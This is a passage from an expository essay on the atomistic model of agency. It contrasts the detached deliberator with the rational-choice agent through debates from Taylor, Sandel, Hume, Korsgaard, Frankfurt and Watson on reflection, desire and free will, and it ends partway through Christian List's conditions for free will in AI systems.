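# The atomistic model of agency and its challenge to rational-choice models in AI

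## What is the atomistic model of agency?

The atomistic model of agency is the view that one can specify what makes someone an agent without mentioning their relationships, their history or the society they live in. On this view, a person comes to family, friends and institutions already able to choose, and those ties then supply things to choose about. The name comes mostly from critics, and few philosophers have claimed it for themselves. Those accused of holding the view often reply that they never did, or not in the form their critics describe.

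Critics call two different models of agency atomistic. One is the detached deliberator, an agent who can step back from any desire and decide whether to act on it. The other is the rational-choice agent of economics and decision theory, which chooses the available option that ranks highest by its own consistent preferences. AI researchers adopted the rational-choice agent when they began to design and analyse systems as maximisers of a numerical score. It is important to distinguish the two models because an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

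### The basic terms

Take a nurse, Ana. A hospital abroad offers her a better-paid post, and her father is ill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers usually narrow agency to intentional action, which is roughly what a being does for a reason, and whatever follows from it. For example, someone who intentionally turns on a light may unintentionally alert a burglar by doing so. On the standard theory, which builds on Donald Davidson's work of the 1960s, an action is intentional when mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. Ana acts intentionally, for instance, if she accepts a post abroad because she wants to earn more and believes the post pays more.

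Nothing in this recipe mentions anyone else. Her father can turn up in it as someone she wants to help, but he is no part of what makes her an agent. (Davidson himself thought that only beings with a language have such mental states. Since people learn to speak from other people, that would bring society back in by another route.)

A desire is a state of mind that disposes someone to bring something about. It need not feel like a craving. Ana's wish to sit with her father and her wish to do what a good daughter would do are both desires in this sense. A preference ranks one option above another, either in the agent's attitudes or in how the agent is disposed to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective, in that they belong to some agent, which may be a person or a group. Ana can desire both the post and the evenings at home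 without preferring one to the other.

Economists once largely assumed that people pursue pleasure, and that to prefer an option was simply to get more pleasure from it. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use rankings instead. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to define preferences through choices alone, with no mention of mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but in modern theory "utility" means numbers that represent a ranking, no longer a quantity of enjoyment.

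Deliberation is thinking about what to do by weighing reasons for and against each option. People do less of it than philosophers tend to assume. Critics of liberalism who draw on Heidegger and Wittgenstein point out that people mostly walk, dress and talk out of habit, and begin to see themselves as making choices when a habit fails. Ana's habits have failed in this way, so her situation is an example that favors the view of agency as deliberate choice.

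Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values, including being able to revise one's plans. Some social scientists use the word in a much weaker sense, to mean only that a decision-maker is separate from its surroundings at the moment it decides. A decision-maker that mechanically applies a fixed ranking of options could meet this weaker definition without having any autonomy in the fuller sense.

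### The detached deliberator and the rational-choice agent

Suppose Ana notices how much the salary attracts her. As a detached deliberator, she can ask whether that attraction gives her any reason to go, and decide not to act on it. Ana herself is supposed to be asking the question, not another of her desires. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of this picture. David Hume's account of reason is incompatible with it, and Iris Murdoch doubted that freedom is only a matter of such moments of choice.

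Some philosophers have tried to explain how people step back from their desires without assuming a detached standpoint. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or to act on. Ana may want the money and also want not to be moved by that desire. The second desire lets her step back from the first without a standpoint outside all her desires.

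David Velleman argued that an agent can apparently disown any of the attitudes that cause an action, so a list of such attitudes may never add up to the agent taking part. He looked for an attitude that nobody could disown and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman gave a similar role to a person's standing policies about which desires to count as reasons. Alfred Mele thought this search misguided because agents, rather than their desires, deliberate and decide. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the agent is simply the human being who acts, in this case Ana. This is a good argument against treating any single desire as the self, but it leaves open how far Ana can distance herself from her desires when she reflects.

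The rational-choice agent has a much simpler constitution. Write A ≽ B for "the agent ranks A at least as high as B". Two conditions then do most of the work of "consistent":

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with A again, 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already paid, but it shows why theorists regard a circular ranking as a defect.

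Completeness seems less plausible, at least for someone in Ana's position. She may have a ranking of her career against her father that she has not yet discovered. She may have no ranking, and could settle the matter in more than one way. Or the two goods may differ so much in kind that she cannot compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for all three possibilities, and illustrates the last with a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of one particular friend or of two particular acquaintances. A theorist who models Ana with a complete ranking assumes that she can make the comparison.

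As a detached deliberator, Ana steps back from both the appeal of the salary and her love for her father, and decides which of them will count as a reason. If she is instead a rational-choice agent, she has a ranking of two whole futures, one with the salary but away from her father and the other on her old ward with him nearby, and she chooses the one she ranks higher.

A rational-choice agent need not be selfish, as Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a political scientist and critic of the theory, points out on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. Rational choice concerns the form of preferences, whatever their content, so Ana maximises just as well if she stays home out of devotion as if she leaves. Jackson objects that if her devotion can enter the model only as something she happens to prefer, she is still satisfying herself, and the model has no place for moral action in Kant's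 sense (doing the right thing because it is right).

A commenter on the post replied that utility in the original theory describes decisions and need not make anyone feel good, so a utility function can describe the behaviour of ants. Jackson wondered what grounds an actor could have for choosing one option over another other than that it brought more utility. His complaint applies to anyone who equates utility with satisfaction, as people often do in practice. It has less force against the formal theory, because Ana's ranking does not include her reasons for it.

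Both pictures treat the agent as complete before its relationships are considered. In a joint post on Duck of Minerva, Daniel Nexon and Jackson grant that rational-choice theorists often trace preferences to social and cultural structures. But they argue that, at the moment of action, these theorists still locate the whole mechanism inside a separate decision-maker.

One reader objected that individuals do not choose their interests, their available strategies or the people they deal with, so the model's supposed individualism is very weak. Nexon and Jackson answer that this confuses where preferences come from with how the model explains action. Their answer seems right, since a theorist can grant that years of family life produced Ana's love for her father and still enter that love as one more item in her ranking. On this model, her father explains what she wants but contributes nothing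 to her being able to choose. Defenders of the detached deliberator can treat her family history the same way, as a source of desires from which she can stand back.

The two pictures conflict over whether an agent can question her own preferences. The detached deliberator can ask "should I care this much about money?", or the same about anything else she wants, but the rational-choice agent has no standpoint from which to ask because it consists only of its preferences. According to Jackson, the theorist can explain a preference for giving flowers over chocolates by the wish to please someone, and can explain that wish by some further aim, but each explanation relies on another unexplained preference, which the theorist has to fix from outside the model.

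### Taylor, Sandel and the origin of the charge

The charge of atomism grew out of an argument in political philosophy. In *Atomism*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1985) writes that people use the term loosely for the social contract theories of the seventeenth century and for later doctrines that inherited their view that individuals form society to serve primarily individual ends. He also applies it to some forms of utilitarianism and to any purely instrumental view of society. He concedes that philosophers might do better to avoid the word, since hardly anyone but atomism's opponents seems to use it.

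Taylor was arguing against the libertarian Robert Nozick. He rejected the thesis that "men are self-sufficient outside of society" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*) and defended Aristotle's view that a human being is a social and political animal. Taylor argued that if people have rights to important liberties because they have a capacity for autonomy, then anyone who asserts those rights must also hold that people ought to develop the capacity, in themselves and in others. Most people, he said, cannot develop it without a certain kind of social and political environment. So anyone who asserts the rights must also support the institutions that maintain that environment, and cannot treat membership of a society as optional.

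A libertarian can reject the second step by saying that one may respect a capacity without having a duty to cultivate it. The claim that matters for agency, that autonomy needs a social setting to develop, is harder to reject.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", unaware of their own social position and values. Michael Sandel replied in 1982 that this thought experiment relies on an "unencumbered self". In a passage that the sociologist Carrigan quotes at length in *Moving beyond abstracted dichotomies in sociological treatments of decision making*, Sandel describes such a self as always keeping "a distinction between the values I have and the person I am", so that there is a "me" behind its aims that does not depend on any of them. In a 1996 lecture, Sandel attributed Americans' growing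 sense of disempowerment to this ideal, which locates liberty in the will of a self free of any ties it has not chosen.

He thought the description did not match how people understand themselves. They are members of a particular family and citizens of a particular country before they choose anything. Ana, for example, never decided to love her father, and it would be odd to tell her that she should have made that decision.

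The "unencumbered self" that Sandel criticizes matches the detached deliberator almost exactly, but it differs from the rational-choice agent, which has no self behind its preferences. Taylor's objection to self-sufficiency can apply to both models, because people have to acquire the ability to reflect, or to form a stable ranking, somewhere. Both criticisms are usually described as objections to "atomism", which probably explains much of the confusion about what the term means.

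Liberals disputed both. Part III of Rawls's book, which few readers reached, deals at length with the psychological and social conditions under which people come to care about justice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that the charge of atomism against him "didn't stick". Rawls's defenders also say that Sandel mistook the veil for a description of what a person is, when its purpose is to limit the arguments people may use about justice. Will Kymlicka accepted that culture supplies the range of lives worth leading, but held that individuals still choose within it. On his account, liberals need the principle that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination", so a woman whose community has fixed ideas about good wives must be able to question them.

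This requires less than the view Sandel attacked. On a natural reading, a person must be able to question any one attachment while relying on the others, but never has to set them all aside at once. Communitarians answered that they need only one counterexample, an attachment so deep that a person cannot give it up without serious psychological damage. A child's love for its mother is a plausible candidate. By the early 1990s both sides had tired of the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both were wrong to think that liberal politics depended on a theory of the self. That settles the political question but leaves the question about agency open.

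Very few participants in the decade-long debate between atomists and communitarians accepted the label for their side. Among those called communitarians, Taylor has identified himself as a liberal, Alasdair MacIntyre denied ever having been a communitarian, and Sandel preferred "republican", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*.

### Two challenges to the rational-choice model

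This discussion raises two separate challenges to rational-choice models. According to the first, people can reflect on their preferences as well as act on them. Ana may ask whether she ought to rank her preferences as she does, and change the ranking because of the answer. If so, a model that starts from fixed preferences misses something she does, even if she is as solitary as Nozick's critics feared.

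The other challenge is that agency may depend on relationships and emotions that rational-choice theorists leave out. Sociologists such as Margaret Archer and Ian Burkitt disagree about how far relationships form an agent. As for emotion, Ana's fear for her father may be part of how she sees what she should do about his illness. If so, a theorist who records that fear only as a weight on one option misses some of what it does.

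These two challenges are in tension. The first is that the rational-choice agent cannot get enough distance from what it wants, and the obvious remedy, the detached deliberator, is just what Sandel objected to. The second is that the agent is already too distant from other people and from its own feelings. It may be possible to accept both. Glynn (2005) argues in *The atomistic self versus the holistic self* that the capacity for critical reflection itself emerges from social structures and relations to others. If so, Ana's ability to question her upbringing would come partly from the people who brought her up.

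## Can a person deliberate apart from their desires?

When Ana asks whether the higher salary is a good enough reason to leave, she seems to stand back from her wish for money and judge it. According to a tradition that began with David Hume in the eighteenth century, she can only be judging that wish by something else she wants. Hume thought people use reason to learn what is true and what leads to what, but all their aims come from their passions. Philosophers call the modern version of his view the Humean theory of motivation.

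### The Humean argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A person acts intentionally only if she has a desire for some end and a belief about how to bring it about.
2. Reasoning on its own gives her only beliefs.
3. No belief is itself a desire, and no belief produces a desire unless it joins up with one she already has.
4. So any desire that she reaches by deliberating comes from desires she had when she began.

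Suppose Ana works out that she could clear her debts in two years on the new salary. This conclusion motivates her only if she wants to clear them. She may want to because she wants to stop worrying about money, and she may have a further reason for wanting that, but her reasons eventually end in something she simply wants.

The first step is the least controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of action now hold that intentions are distinct states that do not reduce to desires and beliefs. But a Humean can accept this and still hold that people form their intentions because of what they want. The serious disagreement is about what reasoning can do.

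Hume thought that when people call a desire unreasonable, they are really finding fault with a belief behind it. Michael Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) illustrates this with an example from Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains gin mixed with petrol. People would say that he had no reason to drink from it. On Hume's account, his only mistake is his false belief about what is in the glass.

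Smith thinks this account is too thin. Someone might want to buy a Picasso, correctly believe that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and still have no desire to buy it. Nothing is wrong with his beliefs, so the fault must be his failure to want the means to his own end. But a man who wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance is not irrational for not wanting to, given the other things he wants. Desires themselves are therefore subject to at least one rational standard, though a modest one, since what it requires people to want depends on what they want already.

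The best-known modern argument for the third step concerns direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world. If Ana believes that her father is recovering and a blood test shows that he isn't, she should change the belief. A desire is a state that the world is supposed to fit. If she wants him to recover and the test is bad, nothing is wrong with the desire, and she has a reason to change the world, perhaps by finding a better doctor. Smith then argues that having a motive means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit. Beliefs are not states of that kind, so no belief can be a motive.

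Some philosophers reply that a single state might both represent how things are and motivate action. Ana's judgement that she ought to stay seems to do both. Humeans respond that a person can have the judgement without the motivation. In a deep depression, Ana might still judge that she ought to visit her father but feel no inclination to get up. That seems a good reason to count two states rather than one, at least in actual people.

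But the argument shows only that no belief is itself a desire, which is half of the third step. As Smith himself insists, it doesn't show that a belief can never lead someone to a new desire by reasoning. Suppose Ana believes that her hospital is bankrupt and that bankrupt hospitals close their wards, and concludes that her ward will close. The first two beliefs explain and justify the third, although nobody would call them her motives for holding it. A belief might explain and justify a desire in the same way. Whether it ever does depends on the rules of practical reasoning, and direction of fit doesn't settle what those are.

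### Desires that come out of deliberation

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished two kinds of desire. Some come over people, as when Ana gets hungry on her shift and her hunger makes her think about lunch. Others, which Nagel called motivated desires, are "arrived at by decision and after deliberation", in words that Smith quotes. Nagel granted that some desire lies behind every intentional action, but denied that this desire must always have an earlier desire behind it.

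Suppose Ana will need to speak another language in a year if she takes a new post. She has no appetite for grammar exercises, but she buys a textbook because she sees that she will need the language. We can now say that she wants to study. On Nagel's view, this desire may simply result from her recognising a reason to study, in which case it can't be the source of that reason.

A Humean will answer that Ana must already have wanted her life to go well next year. Nagel and the Humean both predict that she will buy the textbook, so her behavior can't show which of them is right. They disagree about whether someone with no concern at all for her own future is making a mistake in reasoning, as Nagel thinks, or is merely unusual, as the Humean thinks.

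Smith objects that "motivated" is the wrong word, since a belief that motivated a desire would have to contain a goal, and beliefs don't. This objection only restates the issue as whether beliefs can rationally explain desires, and it doesn't refute Nagel's main point.

Williams's 1979 paper *Internal and External Reasons* defends a Humean view on which a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motivations. Williams understood both motivation and deliberation broadly. A person's motivations include her loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as her cravings. Deliberation includes correcting false beliefs, finding ways to combine several aims, and vividly imagining what an option would be like, which can extinguish old desires and create new ones.

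Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. Owen comes from a family of soldiers, and his relatives insist that the family's honour gives him a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of sound deliberation would persuade him to join. Williams thought the family was claiming an external reason, one that applies to Owen regardless of what he cares about, and that such claims are false or confused.

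He argued that a reason must be something that could explain why someone acts. The supposed reason about family honour doesn't move Owen as he is. It could move him only if he came to believe in it, and that belief would have to come from thinking correctly. But he has nothing to start from that would lead him there. If his relatives bullied him into enlisting, that would explain why he enlisted without showing that he had a reason to.

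Most readers will side with Owen, which makes his case a little too easy a test of Williams's view. Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams had shown only that reasons must be able to move people insofar as they are rational. If rationality includes a principle beyond serving one's existing aims, such as a requirement to take other people's aims into account, then everyone who can reason can deliberate from that principle, whatever they desire. Owen's relatives would still be wrong that he has a reason to join the army. But Williams would need a separate argument that no such principle exists, because his example doesn't show this.

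### Korsgaard's reflective distance

Korsgaard begins her own account, in *The Sources of Normativity*, by contrasting people with other animals. She thinks an animal's attention is fixed on the world, so it goes after what it wants. People can also attend to the wanting. Once Ana notices that the salary attracts her, she no longer simply follows the attraction but has to decide how to respond to it. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel's comment on Korsgaard, quotes the question Ana faces: "Is this desire really a reason to act?"

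Nagel adds that this question arises because each new thing Ana learns about herself by reflecting presents her with another decision. Self-awareness alone would not raise it. If a reliable psychologist tells Ana that her desire for the money is her strongest, she still has to decide whether to go, even if she can now predict what she will do.

Korsgaard uses the example of a lawyer to show how far the questioning can go. The lawyer's rich client has left his money to medical research, but she finds a later will, which she could easily destroy, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She strongly disapproves of the idea of destroying it. But she has read Hume, and believes that she disapproves of such acts only because they usually do harm, which this one won't. So she sets her disapproval aside and leans towards doing what is useful. Korsgaard asks why she should stop there, since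 her inclination towards the useful is another thing she finds in herself and can question just as she questioned her disapproval.

To stop the questioning, Korsgaard borrows an argument from Kant. A free person must act on some principle, but she can't take it from outside herself, and a desire counts as outside until she has endorsed it. So she must act on a principle she regards as her own. Which one she adopts depends on her practical identity, Korsgaard's term for the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Ana is a nurse, a daughter and a citizen, and each of these identities gives her reasons and rules some things out. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they are saying that the action would violate such an identity.

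Korsgaard says that when we deliberate, it is *as if* something over and above our desires were choosing between them. She allows that from the outside it may look as though the strongest desire wins. She does not conclude that a separate self exists, which is the idea that critics of the detached deliberator tend to attack. A Humean can accept nearly all of this as a description of what deliberating is like.

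The difficulty is explaining how this questioning can end. If nothing counts as a reason until Ana has endorsed it, then she must also endorse her identity as a daughter, and whatever standard she uses to endorse it. Korsgaard answers that people can't act without some practical identity, so anyone who acts must value being human, that is, being the kind of creature that needs one. She claims that nobody can coherently reject that identity. A Humean can reply that even if people can't help valuing something, this shows only that they always have a motive, not that the motive has authority over them.

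### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's objection

Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, may explain how a person can reflect on her desires without a standpoint separate from them. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, begins with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it. Frankfurt gives more importance to cases where a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. He calls this a second-order volition and thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

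Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that something other than his own will moved him, although the craving is in a plain sense his. The wanton addict may feel the same craving and the same aversion, but he doesn't care which prevails. He may still be clever about getting the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He can't resist the drug, but in Frankfurt's view he takes it freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

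A Humean should like this account. Frankfurt explains the difference between a person and a creature of impulse using only desires, arranged in levels.

Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a second-order desire is still a desire. Adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why any of the competing desires should represent the person. If Ana wants the money and also wants not to be moved by money, the second desire may not be hers in any deeper way. It may be snobbery she picked up at nursing school. She could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins, and adding a third level raises the same problem.

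Frankfurt had anticipated a similar objection in the original paper. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question to ask. Watson quoted this answer and rejected it. He argued that the stopping point is arbitrary if a decisive commitment just means refusing to go up another level, and that the levels are unnecessary if the commitment itself is what matters.

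Frankfurt came back to the problem in later papers. In 1987 he compared a decisive commitment to the decision to stop checking a sum. A person who has added a column of figures twice may stop because she is confident that another check would give the same total, so her decision to stop is not arbitrary. In 1992 he suggested that identifying with a desire takes no extra act or attitude, only the absence of any inclination to change one's mental state.

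The comparison with arithmetic is apt, but it supports Watson's view as much as Frankfurt's. It makes sense to stop checking a sum because sums have right answers and two checks are evidence of having found one. For a commitment to end the questioning in the same way, the person needs a standard by which the commitment could be right or wrong, and a further desire doesn't provide one. The 1992 proposal needs no such standard, but under it someone who has stopped struggling out of exhaustion seems to qualify as wholehearted.

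### Wanting, valuing and judging

Watson's own proposal is to separate wanting something from valuing it. A woman bathing her screaming child, for example, may have a sudden urge to drown it, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees the slightest merit in acting on the urge, so they give it no weight in deciding what to do, rather than a small weight that larger considerations outweigh.

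The distinction applies to more than wild impulses. In one of Watson's examples, a person in a situation much like Ana's feels reluctant to move away from her family, and guilty at the thought of it, entirely because of her upbringing. She doesn't judge, on reflection, that she ought to stay. Her guilt sounds like a moral judgement but is closer to an appetite. So Ana can't tell what she values just by noticing which feelings she describes in moral language. Watson identifies her values with the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life.

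Watson ties this to decision theory. On Hume's picture, reason calculates probabilities and expected values from whatever values a person starts with. On the picture Watson takes from Plato, reason also sets those starting values. Judging something good already means wanting it to some degree, so reason is itself a source of motivation. Humeans have a long-standing reply, which draws on Hume's view that people mistake their calm passions for reason because these passions direct behaviour without much disturbance. If valuing is just a calm, settled desire, then Watson has only distinguished two kinds of desire.

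Charles Taylor, whose attack on atomism came a few years later, argued that some people's evaluations are richer than this reply suggests. In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor (1976) distinguishes a simple weigher of desires from a strong evaluator. A simple weigher who wants lunch and a swim puts lunch off so that she can have both. She rejects an option only because it happens to get in the way of something she wants more. A strong evaluator also judges desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. If she refuses to run away, it is because she thinks running would be cowardly, and nobody can be courageous while giving in to cowardice, whatever the circumstances.

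The same behaviour can come from either kind of reflection. Taylor describes a man struggling to stop eating cake. He may see his gluttony as degrading and long to be someone with more dignity. Or a friend may persuade him that he is merely trading one satisfaction against others, such as better health and the ability to climb stairs. He gives up the cake either way, but Taylor thinks the man's motive changes along with his description of it, so his struggle becomes a different one.

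As a simple weigher, Ana has to find out whether she wants the salary more than the evenings with her father. As a strong evaluator, she also has to ask whether leaving would be a desertion, or whether staying would be a way of hiding from her own life. These descriptions can be mistaken or self-deceiving, and a large part of her deliberation is choosing between them. A list of how strongly she wants each thing would leave out that part. This does not settle whether an economist could include such judgements in a ranking.

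### One desire at a time, or all of them at once

Korsgaard's argument, like the Humean one, can seem to prove more than it does. It is very plausible that Ana can question any desire she notices. It is tempting to conclude that she can step back from her desires altogether and decide from somewhere outside them. This doesn't follow. Compare two claims:

- For any desire Ana has, there could be a time when she questions it.
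- There could be a time when Ana questions every desire she has.

Being able to step back from any one desire doesn't imply being able to step back from all of them at once. Similarly, any one of the nurses on Ana's ward can take Friday night off, but they can't all take the same Friday off, because each absence depends on somebody else being there. The detached deliberator is defined as an agent who can step back from any desire, but "any" could mean each desire on its own or all of them together.

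Philosophers who believe firmly in reflection also give good reason to think that the second claim is false. Watson argues that a person can dissociate herself from some of her aims and principles only from the standpoint of others that she still holds. If she gave them all up at once, she would have no standpoint and would no longer be an agent. Taylor thinks that people can re-examine even their deepest evaluations, but he says that they have no neutral language for doing so. They must use the terms they already have while accepting that those terms may change.

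Taylor also considers a choice made from outside all one's evaluations. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the fight against the Germans. Sartre thought that only the choice itself could settle the matter. Taylor replies that the young man has a dilemma only because his mother and the fight both already have a claim on him. If his own choice created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. And a choice made without regard to any reason for either option would hardly be a choice at all.

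Ana can question the appeal of the salary by relying on her love for her father and her dislike of being bought. On another day she can question her guilt about leaving by relying on her belief that grown children may live their own lives. She can question that belief too, perhaps after talking to an aunt who never left home. Over several years she might revise nearly everything she cares about. But if she tries to set aside the salary, her father, her pride in her work and her wish to be fair all at once, her father's illness becomes just a fact about a man in a hospital bed. It gives her no reason to stay or go, and she has no way to begin deliberating.

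People resist their strongest urges, judge their desires, and can gain new ones through deliberation. A Humean can accept all this by using "desire" for any state that disposes a person to bring something about. In that broad sense, though, it is almost trivial that nobody deliberates apart from their desires, since whatever moved Ana to question one of her desires would count as another. If "desire" means an appetite or an urge, then people deliberate apart from their desires every day.

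Korsgaard and those who agree with her can accept that reflection always relies on something the person is not questioning at the time. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because Korsgaard's deliberator always reflects as someone in particular. But they have to reject the claim that everything Ana relies on is merely something she happens to want. They think some considerations ought to count with her whatever she currently cares about, and Humeans deny this. The argument from self-consciousness doesn't settle the disagreement, because both theories are compatible with a person who can question each of her desires in turn and never has to do more than that.

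### Is Korsgaard an atomist?

Korsgaard is an odd target for critics of the detached deliberator, though they often have someone like her in mind. On her account, the identities that give Ana her reasons are mostly social, since being a daughter or a nurse requires other people.

Korsgaard also argues that reasons are public. She draws an analogy with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language only its speaker could understand is impossible, because the speaker could never be wrong about what a word meant. If a stranger calls out Ana's name in the street, she can walk on, but she will now be ignoring someone, and she will probably feel that she owes an excuse. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, Korsgaard thinks that they are reasoning together towards one shared decision. She finds it much less natural to say that each consults private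 reasons alone and then announces the result.

The case for shared reasons is weaker than the case for shared meanings. Ana can't hear her father's request to stay as mere noise, but a confidence trickster understands his victim's words perfectly and still gives her interests no weight. Korsgaard answers such a person by asking how he would like it if somebody did the same to him. The question usually makes people uncomfortable, but it isn't clear that someone who shrugs it off has made an error in reasoning.

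She has a sharper reply to communitarians such as Sandel. Someone who argues that people need particular ties is making a claim about all human beings, so he has to step back from his own ties and consider what people in general need. He now values his family partly because people need families, which is already a more detached view than he started with.

Whether this makes Korsgaard's view non-atomistic depends on how far it requires reasons to be shared. She says Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language, as long as its speaker could in principle teach it to someone else. If reasons work the same way, they must be shareable, but a solitary person could still have them. She also treats the ability to step back from an impulse as part of the structure of the human mind, and describes it without mentioning other people. So on her view, other people supply most of what Ana reasons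 about and can take part in her reasoning, but Ana's capacity to reflect may not depend on them at all.

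## What does it mean to say that a person could have chosen otherwise?

Suppose Ana turns the post down. Some months later, short of money, she tells a friend that she could have taken it. People say such things all the time and usually understand each other, but her remark could mean any of these:

- She would have taken the post if she had wanted to.
- She could have taken it with the same desires and the same past.
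- Taking it was open to her as an agent, whatever the particles in her brain were doing.

The detached deliberator needs at least one of these to be true, because stepping back from a desire has little point if you are bound to act on it anyway.

The differences matter because of determinism, the view that the state of the universe at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they could not.

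### What Ana would have done and what she could have done

Many compatibilists favour the first reading. Even if the past settled that Ana would decline, it did so through what she wanted, and if she had wanted something else she would have accepted. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher Christian List gave the example of having drunk coffee that morning. On this reading, he could have had tea because, with a slightly different history, he might have wanted tea and would then have had it.

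The claim that someone would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to can be true even when he plainly had no choice. Keith Lehrer imagined a person who can't bring himself to take a red sweet because red sweets remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to make that choice. A compatibilist can add that the person must also be able to make the other choice, but then "able" needs explaining. List's own objection is that he wants to say tea was open to him that morning, and a fact about a slightly different world doesn't establish that.

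The second reading gives him what he wants. On this reading, Ana could have accepted even if every desire, memory and brain cell had been exactly as it was just before she decided. If determinism is true, she could not have accepted under those same conditions.

But if determinism is false, her choice looks like luck. Two Anas could be alike in every thought and feeling until the last second, when one accepts and the other declines, and nothing about either of them would explain the difference. Defenders of this reading answer that each Ana acts for a reason she really has, one for the salary and one for her father. Those reasons explain why each Ana did what she did, but they don't explain why she chose that option over the other, and Ana's freedom was meant to give her control over which one she chose.

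### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise.

In Harry Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black, who is an excellent judge of such things, sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make sure that Jones decides for it. (Later versions usually give Black a device in Jones's brain.) Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

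David Widerker and Robert Kane, among others, replied by asking how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Black must rely on some earlier sign, such as a blush or a pattern of brain activity. If the sign guarantees the decision, then the example assumes that something already determined Jones's choice, and an incompatibilist will deny that he was responsible. If the sign is merely reliable, Jones could still have decided the other way, so he had an alternative.

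This is a good reply to anyone who offers the case as a proof, but it is less effective against the idea behind the case, which is that Black's presence has nothing to do with why Jones acted. People deciding whether to blame Jones will ask about his reasons, and Black's presence isn't one of those reasons. Even so, Frankfurt's case concerns blame after the event. Jones didn't know about Black, and while he was deciding, he believed he had two options.

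### List's open options in a deterministic world

List thinks compatibilists who drop the requirement of alternatives have weakened the concept of free will. He defends the third reading, on which Ana really had two options even if physics allowed only one future.

His argument depends on levels of description. Suppose that Ana's brain and surroundings could be in either of two microscopic states, m₁ and m₂, so alike that no description of her beliefs, wishes and intentions would distinguish them. Under the laws of physics, m₁ leads only to a state in which she accepts the post, and m₂ only to one in which she declines, so each microscopic state has one possible successor. But when we describe Ana as an agent, m₁ and m₂ count as a single state, "torn between the salary and her father", which has two possible successors. List concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is deterministic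 without specifying the level.

One objection is that a person only seems able to choose otherwise because we don't know enough, just as a tossed coin seems able to land either way because nobody has measured the toss well enough. List answers that something can be real even if it is missing from particle physics. Unemployment, universities and the solidity of a table are examples. He would also say that a coin isn't choosing, however open its future may be, because it has no beliefs or aims.

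An incompatibilist can grant that Ana's options are as real as unemployment and still object that she was in m₂, from which only declining could follow. If Ana's whole psychological state was compatible with either choice, then her choice depended on whether she was in m₁ or m₂, which is not part of her psychology. The worry about luck therefore returns at the level of agents. List has explained rather well what people mean when they say that a voter could have voted for someone else, but whether an option that is open in this sense is enough to justify punishing someone remains in dispute.

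### List's test for AI systems

Nothing in this account requires a brain. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies it to machines, using three conditions that he takes to be necessary and sufficient for free will:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
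- Causal control: its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention meets the third condition because it makes the difference to whether he raises his arm. Without the intention he would not have raised it, and with the intention he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances. No exact pattern of firing neurons meets this condition, because a slightly different pattern would usually have raised his arm too.

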